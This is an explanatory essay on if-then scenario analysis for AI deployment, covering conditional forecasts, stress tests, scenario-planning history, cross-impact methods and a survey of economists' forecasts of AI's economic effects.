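# If-Then Scenario Analysis of Advanced AI Deployment

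## What an if-then scenario claims

An if-then scenario of AI deployment describes what would follow if AI systems with a given ability came into use on a given scale, without predicting that they will. In an invented example, by the end of 2028, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can settle routine motor-insurance claims, and one country's insurers send them half of those claims. Within two years, the insurers employ a fifth fewer claims handlers.

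The "if" covers what the agents can do and how many claims insurers send them, and the "then" is the fall in employment. Anyone who proposes the scenario is claiming that the first would lead to the second. A critic can agree that the agents are coming but reject that claim, perhaps because insurers would keep the handlers and clear their backlog. Doubting that insurers will hand over half their claims by 2028 is a reason to spend time on another scenario, but it doesn't show that this one is wrong.

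A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if certain conditions hold, such as a 70 per cent chance that employment falls by a fifth or more if the agents arrive and the insurers use them that widely. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of the same fall without assuming either condition, so it has to account for every way the fall could happen, including those in which no insurer ever buys an agent.

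### The skeleton

Scenarios of this kind share a structure:

baseline + assumptions + shock → response rules → outcomes

The baseline is the dated description of present conditions and trends from which the scenario departs. If the number of handlers was going to fall by 15 per cent anyway, and the scenario has it fall by 20 per cent, only 5 percentage points can be attributed to the agents. The assumptions specify what the author holds fixed, such as the number of accidents and the law on who must sign off a claim. The shock is the assumed change in capability or deployment whose consequences the author wants to trace.

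A response rule is an assumption about what an actor does in each situation the scenario can produce. For example, an insurer that saves money on claims might cut premiums or move its claims handlers to disputed cases. A regulator that sees complaints double might order human review. The outcome is the resulting state of affairs, measured by a quantity the author named beforehand.

The American bank stress test has the same structure. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), the baseline stays close to the average projection of outside forecasters, with unemployment at 4.5 per cent in late 2025 and 4.2 per cent by early 2029. The shock is that investors abruptly become less willing to take risks, and share prices fall by about 58 per cent within three quarters. Households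 then cut their spending, and firms cut jobs and investment. These are response rules, although the Fed presents them partly as narrative and partly through a small model of the economy. Unemployment rises to 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2027.

The Fed's staff then feed the scenario and data from the banks into another set of models (Federal Reserve, 2026). FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, a secondary summary, reports that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined ratio of top-quality capital would drop from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent.

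When the Federal Reserve (2026) announced the scenarios in February, it warned readers not to take them as predictions. The Board generally makes the imagined recession harsher when the economy is expanding or asset prices have risen, partly so that the test does not amplify the business cycle. It does not base the severity on how probable such a recession is. The Fed does stand behind its estimates of the losses the recession would cause, but it has left room to correct them. It kept the banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models.

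### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

The two kinds of forecast are linked by a sum. Divide the future into cases that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. Then

P(outcome) = the sum, over all cases, of P(case) × P(outcome given that case).

For the insurance scenario, with invented probabilities:

| Case | P(case) | P(employment falls by a fifth or more, given the case) | Product |
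|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can settle claims, and insurers send them half or more | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Agents can settle claims, and insurers send them less than half | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Agents cannot settle claims | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.16 |

So the same person can consistently believe that the fall is 70 per cent likely given the "if" and 16 per cent likely overall. Only 7 of those 16 percentage points come from cases where the "if" happens. If employment did drop by a fifth, the probability that widespread use of agents had come first would be slightly under half.

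Now suppose she decides that such wide use is far-fetched, cuts its probability from 0.10 to 0.01 and adds the difference to the bottom row. The overall forecast drops to about 10 per cent. The 70 per cent figure stays the same, because she has learnt nothing about what insurers would do if they used the agents that widely. Similarly, an engineer who reports that a village would flood if the dam above it failed can be right even if the dam stands for another two centuries.

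A scenario's author has to defend the probability of the outcome given the condition, which in the insurance scenario is the 70 per cent chance that employment falls if insurers use the agents widely. Elementary logic instead counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. On that reading, the insurance scenario is 97 per cent likely to be true, since it fails only where insurers use the agents widely and employment holds up (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03). It would also become more likely to be true as its "if" became less plausible.

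The same multiplication applies to long scenarios. If a story has six steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 26 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports an ongoing disagreement about detailed scenarios. Proponents like them because a critic has to point to the step he finds implausible. Sceptics answer that a series of plausible steps can still make an implausible whole. One can accept both points, because the sceptics' arithmetic bears on whether the whole story will happen, and much less on whether any one step would follow from the last.

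Some published scenarios depart from the if-then form. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 narrative in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve, is partly a forecast. Manuel's forum post sharing the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, quotes its authors' description of it as their "best guess". In a footnote to the scenario itself, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the story shows roughly their mode, the single most likely course of events, and that their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when a forecaster thinks that progress might take much longer than expected but cannot go much faster.

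By late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. This corrects the scenario if it is read as a forecast. If it is read as an if-then claim, the change makes the "if" less likely to happen by 2027, but what would follow once AI systems automated AI research is still an open question.

### Capability and deployment

Capability is what AI systems can do, and deployment is how much people and firms use them. The insurance scenario needs to specify both. Suppose the insurers receive a million routine claims a year. Sending 5 per cent to the agents takes 50,000 claims away from human staff, and sending half takes away 500,000, with no change in what the agents can do. With the share held at half, agents that fail on 2 per cent of their claims return 10,000 to human staff, while agents that fail on 30 per cent return 150,000.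 If a scenario specifies only capability or only deployment, readers will make different assumptions about the other.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system; it is deployed in widely used products or workflows; and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

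The past provides no standard delay between the stages of a scenario. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison is loose, since signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, but it shows that using a lag from the past requires justification.

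The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers is weak evidence of how long deployment takes. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues at one point attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment, but elsewhere in the same review they list the gap among the effects of how the survey worded its questions.

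Whether capability or deployment matters more depends on the outcome. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before anyone sells it, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be triggered by demonstrated capability. They argue that labour policy can wait for visible economic effects, provided that governments build the means of responding in advance. Even in the pathogen case, an author has to specify who has access to the model, which is a claim about very small-scale deployment.

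### Where the method comes from

The origins of scenario planning are widely attributed to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND, according to *Scenario planning* by SRI, a research institute that helped formalise the technique. Kahn did foresight work for the American military at RAND in the 1950s and became publicly known in 1960 with *On Thermonuclear War*. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* records that he had left by 1962 to co-found the Hudson Institute.

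The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an early statement of the method, contains most of its basic elements. It defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events and explicitly not as a predictive device. To be plausible, a scenario must start from a reasonable version of the present, and its characters must behave as analysts believe decision-makers would. These two requirements correspond to a baseline and response rules. *The Use of Scenarios* also warns against considering only the most probable situations, because much of real history would have looked implausible beforehand. It acknowledges that scenarios may not help with possibilities they leave out.

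Companies began using the technique in the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces its move from thermonuclear defence projects into corporate planning and describes it as "non-calculative". The best-known case is Royal Dutch Shell. In the usual account, which WikiEducator's *A brief history* repeats, a team under the oil executive Pierre Wack helped Shell through the oil crisis of the 1970s, while many competitors were unprepared. This single case is remembered because it went well, so it is weak evidence of how often scenarios help.

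Bank stress tests added calculation to scenario analysis. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the Fed to run one every year. Climate scientists adopted scenarios because future warming depends on emissions, which depend on choices people have yet to make. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published forty emission paths without assigning them probabilities. Large expert communities have worked on climate models for decades. Sarma and colleagues find that the models used to forecast advanced AI, by contrast, come from a few small teams and have had little independent testing.

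### Why RAND's reviewers ask for conditional questions

The 2026 review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They state that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The drafts contained some wrong or non-existent citations, and each author then checked every reference. The review synthesises published work and adds no new data, so its recommendations are best taken as arguments.

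Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and that nobody can yet check the forecasters' accuracy because AGI has not arrived. They advise planners to stop optimising around a date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, because it is plausible and would be grave. Sarma and colleagues want AI scenarios handled in the same way, including those with short timelines. Even an improbable "if" can justify a plan, because the case for planning rests on the damage as well as the probability.

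Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how timelines or capabilities would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because a plain probability gives an official very little to act on. If she knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance, she does not know whether anything she could do would change it. Suppose the event has a 25 per cent chance if her government does nothing and a 10 per cent chance if it sets up an inspection body, and that doing nothing is twice as likely. The overall probability is still 20 per cent, but she can now compare the 15-point difference with the cost of inspectors, provided that the inspectors would cause the difference and are not just more common in safer circumstances.

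The reasoning seems right to the extent that the official really has a choice. The review offers no trial of whether agencies make better decisions after receiving conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the habit will not spread by itself and think senior officials will have to direct agencies to combine forecasts with scenario planning. Forecasts also influence investment and regulation, which makes any published number harder to use.

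They would add triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They are wary of tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and none of those milestones alone changed policy dramatically.

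## Writing down the starting conditions and the assumptions

The triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose are useful only if the scenario includes a baseline, which is a record of current conditions.

An author first picks a baseline date and writes down what people knew then. For AI deployment, the entries cover capability, adoption, investment and the rules in force. Each entry needs a unit and the date of the observation, which may be months before the baseline date. The author also lists laws that have passed but are not yet in force, with their starting dates, so that nobody attributes their effects to the shock.

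The author then marks each entry as measured, extrapolated or judged. The share of firms that reported using AI last month is a measured entry, the share that will use it next autumn if the trend continues is an extrapolated one, and an engineer's estimate that agents would fail on one office task in ten is a judged one. A reader who doubts an entry can see whether to look for a better survey, question the trend or ask another engineer.

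The assumptions come last. Most of them stay fixed, and the author lets a few vary.

### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question. Willison (2026) quotes both versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The old one covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and the new one covers AI used in "any of its business functions".

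Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the series, puts use at 17.3 per cent just after the question changed and at 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Joining the old series to the new one would produce a jump of about 70 per cent within weeks, most of it probably due to the new wording. Under the new question alone, use rose by two-fifths in less than eleven months. If a scenario published in October 2026 used a baseline from the previous November, its readers would attribute 7 percentage points of earlier growth to the shock.

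Official summaries go out of date just as fast. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent for December 2025 to May 2026. By the end of June, the figure had reached 21.7 per cent.

The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the first survey with the new term, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name confused people. But the share using AI among firms that gave a definite answer rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, so the fall in yes answers is poor evidence of falling adoption. The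 latest figure in Kent Applied's table, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0 per cent.

Extrapolating a trend is riskier still. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the Bureau's November 2025 release to argue that business adoption had flattened, and reported a sharp fall among firms with more than 250 employees. That may have accurately described the preceding months, but under the new question, use among the largest firms rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October, according to Willison's averages.

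Firms' plans have been a better guide, at least over six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that in early 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a supplement to the Census survey, gives a current rate of use of 18 per cent and an expected rate of 22 per cent for mid-2026. The July surveys found a rate of just under 22 per cent. Two successes aren't many, but they would justify including such plans in a baseline, marked as judged.

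The level also depends on what counts as use. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, though the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

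For a scenario about jobs, it makes sense to weight firms by how many people they employ. In the Census supplement, this raises the adoption rate from 18 to 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. The weighted figure still counts all of a firm's employees if one department used a chatbot once in the previous fortnight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 per cent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

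AI systems can also outgrow the tests used in capability entries. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used RE-Bench in its 2025 scenarios. This test, built by the research organisation METR, compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to every participant, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, by Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

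By April 2025 there were newer models, but evaluators had run them on only some of the tasks and with tighter limits, so CFG kept 0.75 as its baseline. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 1.21 for the end of that year. CFG expected the test to stop being informative before scores reached about 1.7. A baseline for late 2026 that reused the 0.75 would describe two-year-old systems, using a test that may no longer be informative for newer ones.

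### Choosing what to vary

Every factor an author allows to vary multiplies the number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, illustrates this with earlier work. Three possible arrival times for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe give nine scenarios, which a person can think through one at a time. Hua and Belfield examined each variable separately in their study of EU competition law because its five variables give 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues use 14 variables, which give 15,116,544 combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for working through combinations by hand at four to six variables.

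Examining variables separately saves work but misses their joint effects. For example, a later date for AGI might be better if AI is hard to make safe, but worse if making it safe is easy and the delay only postpones the benefits.

A factor is worth varying if the author is unsure of it and it would change the outcome. The danger is that nobody thinks to vary such a factor. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British government kept influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 but, in its preparations, did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

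Mengesha and colleagues want authors to declare their axes in advance and then find a scenario for every combination. Three yes-or-no axes give eight scenarios for each kind of threat. Mengesha and colleagues found that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew up from the set. Covering every combination would prevent this sort of imbalance, but only along the declared axes. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe. They acknowledge that their collection suits a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

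### How CFG got from 512 combinations to ten endings

Morphological analysis means listing the possible states of each factor, forming every combination and discarding the inconsistent ones. CFG used it between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, mostly by removing those that were causes or consequences of the others. One of the original factors was the result of the November 2024 US presidential election, which was known before the project ended.

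Each of the nine factors is either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, even if nobody deploys them for it. Staff then looked for pairs and triplets of states to exclude. Excluding one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128.

CFG excluded 128 combinations by assuming that the US and China will not enter an AI arms race unless AI can automate AI research. This is a substantive claim about how two governments will respond, and anyone who rejects it would want to restore those combinations. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) cause no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy. It says these omitted futures are not unlikely, so the final set does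 not cover every plausible future.

Whether an exclusion is valid also depends on how its terms are defined. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG rules out combining a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least a year ahead of all others, with a narrow American lead over China. In its list of factors, "narrow" means that the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, so the two states conflict if the front-runner is American. But where CFG explains the exclusion, it describes the same factor as an American lead of at least a year, which is compatible with an American front-runner.

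Staff grouped the surviving combinations into ten initial storylines and sent drafts to a group that eventually grew to 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but after the experts commented, it added an ending in which the rivalry persists. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts, and CFG took some of its upper limits on computing power from *AI 2027*, so agreement between the two works is weak confirmation of either.

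CFG's *The future of AI* arranges five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings, along two axes. The first is whether progress is gradual or AI-automated research makes it rapid, and the second is whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. Because two axes give only four combinations, they mainly help readers navigate the five scenarios. CFG considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it.

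Each scenario opens with its assumptions. In *Plateau*, AI capabilities level off as high-quality data runs out, agents struggle with long tasks, firms take years to integrate AI into complex processes, and investors lose interest. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending called *A bright winter*, the run yields only modest gains and AI shares crash, but people keep using existing products. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a comparable open-weight model, a research group breaks its safeguards, and hackers then use it.

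The second ending contradicts the scenario's first assumption, because in that ending a larger training run does produce much more reliable agents. A reader who wants to test the if-then claim therefore needs a separate list of assumptions for each ending.

The numbers in CFG's graphs are also assumptions. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off. CFG chose these rates to fit the stories and describes its estimates as illustrative.

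The main drawback for work on deployment is that adoption is not one of the nine factors. CFG considered job losses and rapid uptake of AI, but classed both as consequences of other factors. An author studying the effects of wide deployment has to make adoption a separate factor.

### Scoring how factors affect each other

CFG's staff decided which combinations to exclude by discussion. Cross-impact balance replaces part of that discussion with arithmetic. For every pair of factors, experts score how strongly each state of one favours or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the rule:

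score of a state = the sum of the effects on it from the current states of all the other factors.

A combination is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

This example has three factors with two states each: agents are reliable or unreliable, adoption is wide or narrow, and rules on agents are strict or light. The scores below are invented. Opposite states get the same score with the sign reversed, so reliable agents give wide adoption +2 and narrow adoption −2.

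| Current state | Effect on "reliable" | Effect on "wide adoption" | Effect on "strict rules" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | | +2 | −1 |
| Unreliable agents | | −2 | +1 |
| Wide adoption | +1 | | +2 |
| Narrow adoption | −1 | | −2 |
| Strict rules | 0 | −1 | |
| Light rules | 0 | +1 | |

Now consider the future that an AI company might describe to investors, with reliable agents, wide adoption and light rules. Reliability scores +1, because widespread use exposes faults that developers can fix. Wide adoption scores 2 + 1 = +3. Strict rules score −1 + 2 = +1, which leaves light rules at −1. The combination is inconsistent because reliable agents reduce the pressure for regulation, but wide adoption increases it by more.

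If the rules become strict, wide adoption still scores 2 − 1 = +1 and nothing else needs to change. The combination of reliable agents, wide adoption and strict rules is therefore consistent. The only other consistent combination of the eight is unreliable agents, narrow adoption and light rules.

The result depends heavily on the +2 for the effect of wide adoption on strict rules. With a score of +1, strict and light rules would tie and the prospectus would pass. The score also already includes a regulatory response to wide adoption, so an author who uses this matrix to choose a starting combination and then adds that response as a separate rule counts it twice.

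Ross and Ross warn that a combination can pass the consistency test and still make an incoherent story. Passing also does not show how probable the combination is.

### Simulated experts and added shocks

Filling in a matrix takes a lot of expert time. With 15 factors of three states each, experts must agree on 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to fill one in for a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. They prompted the model to simulate five experts in fields such as policy, technology and public attitudes, who were to argue and not agree too quickly. Each score required a consensus and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

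They then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps. Each simulation drew new scores around the agreed values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 where the simulated experts were confident and as much as 1.5 where they weren't. They also added two kinds of random shock. One altered the matrix, to test whether combinations stayed consistent if the experts had been somewhat wrong, and the other nudged factors between closely matched states. A second simulated panel, made up of stakeholders, chose one of four candidate paths.

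The share of paths with emissions in line with net zero grew over time, as the agreed scores implied. In the chosen path, German climate policy tightens in 2045. This change came from a random draw, so it has no political explanation.

The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can trace how the panel arrived at a score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. But one model played all five characters, so they are not independent sources, and their agreement adds little to the model's own opinion. Ross and Ross ran the process without human participants, so the results don't show whether real experts would have given similar scores. They suggest that people could check or override individual steps, which seems a more sensible way to use the process.

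Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, reused the German data to separate several reasons why paths might differ. He ran four types of simulation, 500 times each: one with an unusually strong shock in 2030, one with random shocks only, one with an uncertain matrix, and one that compared three alternative matrices. With the uncertain matrix, 14 of the 500 paths (2.8 per cent) ended in high emissions. In the other types, that outcome stayed at or near zero, so an analysis that relied on the best-estimate matrix would hardly have shown it.

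In the simulations with the strong 2030 shock, 43 per cent of the periods ended in an inconsistent combination. That is partly an artefact of Ross's limit on how many times the factors could adjust within a period. He also changed several settings at once between the types of simulation, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of any single cause. He cautions that 2.8 per cent is not a probability of high emissions, and objects to treating such results as tested economic projections. Neither paper has been peer reviewed, and neither concerns AI deployment.

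Redrawing the scores is still an easy check to borrow. In the three-factor example, suppose the score for the effect of wide adoption on strict rules has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The prospectus combination then passes in about 16 per cent of draws. An author who had discarded it because of a single score might want to restore it.

### An invented economy

Suppose AI agents become able to do tasks that account for 20 per cent of an economy's wage bill. All the numbers are invented.

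| Quantity | Invented value | Status in a real scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents can do, as a share of the wage bill | 20% | Judged, from studies of individual tasks |
| Share of those tasks, by wage value, for which firms adopt agents | 30% | Assumed, as the deployment part of the shock |
| Net cost saving on the tasks for which firms adopt agents | 30% | Extrapolated from trials |
| Labour's share of GDP | 60% | Measured, from national accounts |
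| Displaced work reabsorbed within the period | 50% | Judged |

The first two rows describe the shock, listing capability and deployment separately. The saving is net, so a task that used to cost a firm 100 in wages now costs 70, including the agents and the people who check their work. Work counts as reabsorbed if employers find other paid uses for it before the period ends. The 50 per cent refers to the amount of work, not the number of people, since many workers might each lose a few hours. In the baseline, no firm uses agents for these tasks, and output and employment stay level.

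The 30 per cent adoption rate and the Census Bureau's 25 per cent measure different things. The Bureau's figure is the share of firms that used any AI in a two-week period, whereas the invented figure is the share of suitable work that firms hand over to AI. Even if every firm used AI, the share of suitable work handed over could be far below 30 per cent.

Changing the assumed adoption rate might also change the average cost saving, because firms would probably start with the tasks on which agents save the most. An author who raises adoption from 30 to 60 per cent therefore has to decide whether the average saving is still 30 per cent, and write down why.

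## Asking experts what would follow

Two of the five numbers in the invented economy are based on judgement, and working out the consequences will require further judgements about how firms and workers react. An author can make these judgements alone or ask experts for conditional forecasts.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public on how the US economy would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in industry and 25 in policy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

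Only about 3 per cent of the experts who received an invitation completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often based in Europe than those invited, and just two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues therefore reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent. This made little difference to most results, but it changed one of the study's headline numbers. The reweighting lowered the median forecast of labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who work or are looking for work) in 2050 under rapid progress from 58 to 55 per cent.

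### Three levels of capability

The scenarios describe what AI systems can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, they write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, they complete nearly all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, they outperform every freelance programmer, do years of research in months or days, and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. An ability counts only if a system is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional.

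Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might delay the use of these systems, so each respondent had to decide how much deployment to assume. The economists' answers to another survey question show roughly what they assumed. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 24 per cent of work hours in 2030 under rapid progress, compared with 8 per cent under slow progress. Their forecasts of growth and jobs under rapid progress therefore describe an economy in which about three-quarters of work hours still involve no generative AI.

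The survey began with general questions about AI's effects on society, growth and jobs. Respondents then gave probabilities for the three scenarios, took a short quiz on current AI, made near-term forecasts, and forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050. For each outcome, the form listed the unconditional forecast first, then the forecasts under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The survey ended with questions about policies.

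People said how important they expected AI to be before they forecast anything, and this order may have influenced their answers. The question about the scenarios also included the average answers from an earlier expert panel, which leaned towards moderate progress. The forecasting screens showed historical data, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to it.

The question asked which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose at the end of 2030 as the best description of the world, so that each scenario could be judged to have happened or not. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 per cent, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent.

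### What the economists expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts, with GDP growth as an annual average over the preceding five years.

| Outcome | Recent level | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

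Under rapid progress, the economy in 2050 would be about a quarter larger than in the unconditional forecast. Labour force participation would be lower than at any time since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and wealth would be as concentrated as in the late 1930s. These changes are big, but growth would be far below the 30 per cent a year that some researchers have discussed. In their written reasons, the economists cited the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

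AI experts expect growth of 5.3 per cent in 2050 if progress is rapid. The paper's abstract gives "around 4%" because that figure combines their forecasts with the economists'.

The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty, and extreme answers barely affect them. The economists' typical 80 per cent interval for growth runs from 1 to 7 per cent for 2050 under rapid progress. One superforecaster put his 10th percentile for growth at −100 per cent, the value the survey reserved for an end to human economic activity, because he thought advanced AI might well cause human extinction.

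The medians for different outcomes also don't form a single scenario. Among economists who forecast growth of at least 5 per cent in 2030 under rapid progress, the median forecast for participation in 2050 is 46.6 per cent, compared with 58 per cent among the others. An author who combines 3.5 per cent growth with 55 per cent participation may be describing a future that none of the economists had in mind. Taking both numbers from the same respondents would be safer.

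Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for around 10 million lost jobs by 2050 under rapid progress. Labour force participation, which was 62 per cent in February 2026, falls by 7 points in their rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in their slow one. They multiply the 4.2-point difference by about 270 million people to get 11 million, which they round down. This assumes that AI eliminates no jobs in the slow scenario and that the two scenarios differ only in AI. Karger and colleagues warn that the scenarios probably differ in other ways too.

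### Disagreement about effects and about pace

Two experts can give different forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what that progress would do. To separate these, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

Karger and colleagues fitted one probability distribution to each economist's unconditional forecasts and another to that economist's forecasts for rapid progress. They used these distributions, and the economist's probability of rapid progress, to work out what the economist must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. For 11 to 21 per cent of economists, depending on the question, no possible distribution fitted, so the researchers left those answers out. They then pooled the remaining answers and divided each part of the variance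 into individual uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

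Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so even a single economist with fixed views on AI progress would give a wide range. Disagreement about AI's effects contributes far more than disagreement about the pace of progress.

By a rough calculation, the economists' growth forecasts differ less because of disagreement about AI's pace than because of disagreement about growth at a given pace. A quarter of the economists give rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter give it 20 per cent or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, this gap changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. By contrast, the lower and upper quartiles for growth under moderate progress are 2.2 and 3.0 per cent, so two economists who agree about AI's pace can still differ by 0.8 percentage points.

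The economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters broadly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI. A modified version of his view could still be consistent with this evidence. People who expect growth of 20 or 30 per cent may picture far more capable systems than the rapid scenario describes, and few of them took part in the survey. Respondents may also have imagined different AI abilities when reading the same scenario, so some of their disagreement about effects could be disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

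A bigger problem is that the analysis merges the slow and moderate progress scenarios, so two economists who disagree sharply about which of those is coming will appear to disagree about effects. "Effects" also includes adoption, which the scenarios leave open. Still, the evidence supports the conclusion that an author who wants experts to agree on the "then" will gain more by specifying deployment than by refining the date when a capability arrives.

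### Checking whether one person's answers agree

The three scenarios cover every case in the survey, so a respondent's unconditional forecast of average growth should equal the sum of her forecasts for the three scenarios, each weighted by the probability she gives that scenario.

Suppose a respondent assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to slow, moderate and rapid progress, and expects growth of 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0 per cent in those scenarios. Her answers imply an unconditional forecast of 0.8 + 1.25 + 0.4 = 2.45 per cent. A stated forecast of 2.5 per cent would be close enough, but 3.0 per cent would be more than half a point too high, and she should revise at least one of her answers.

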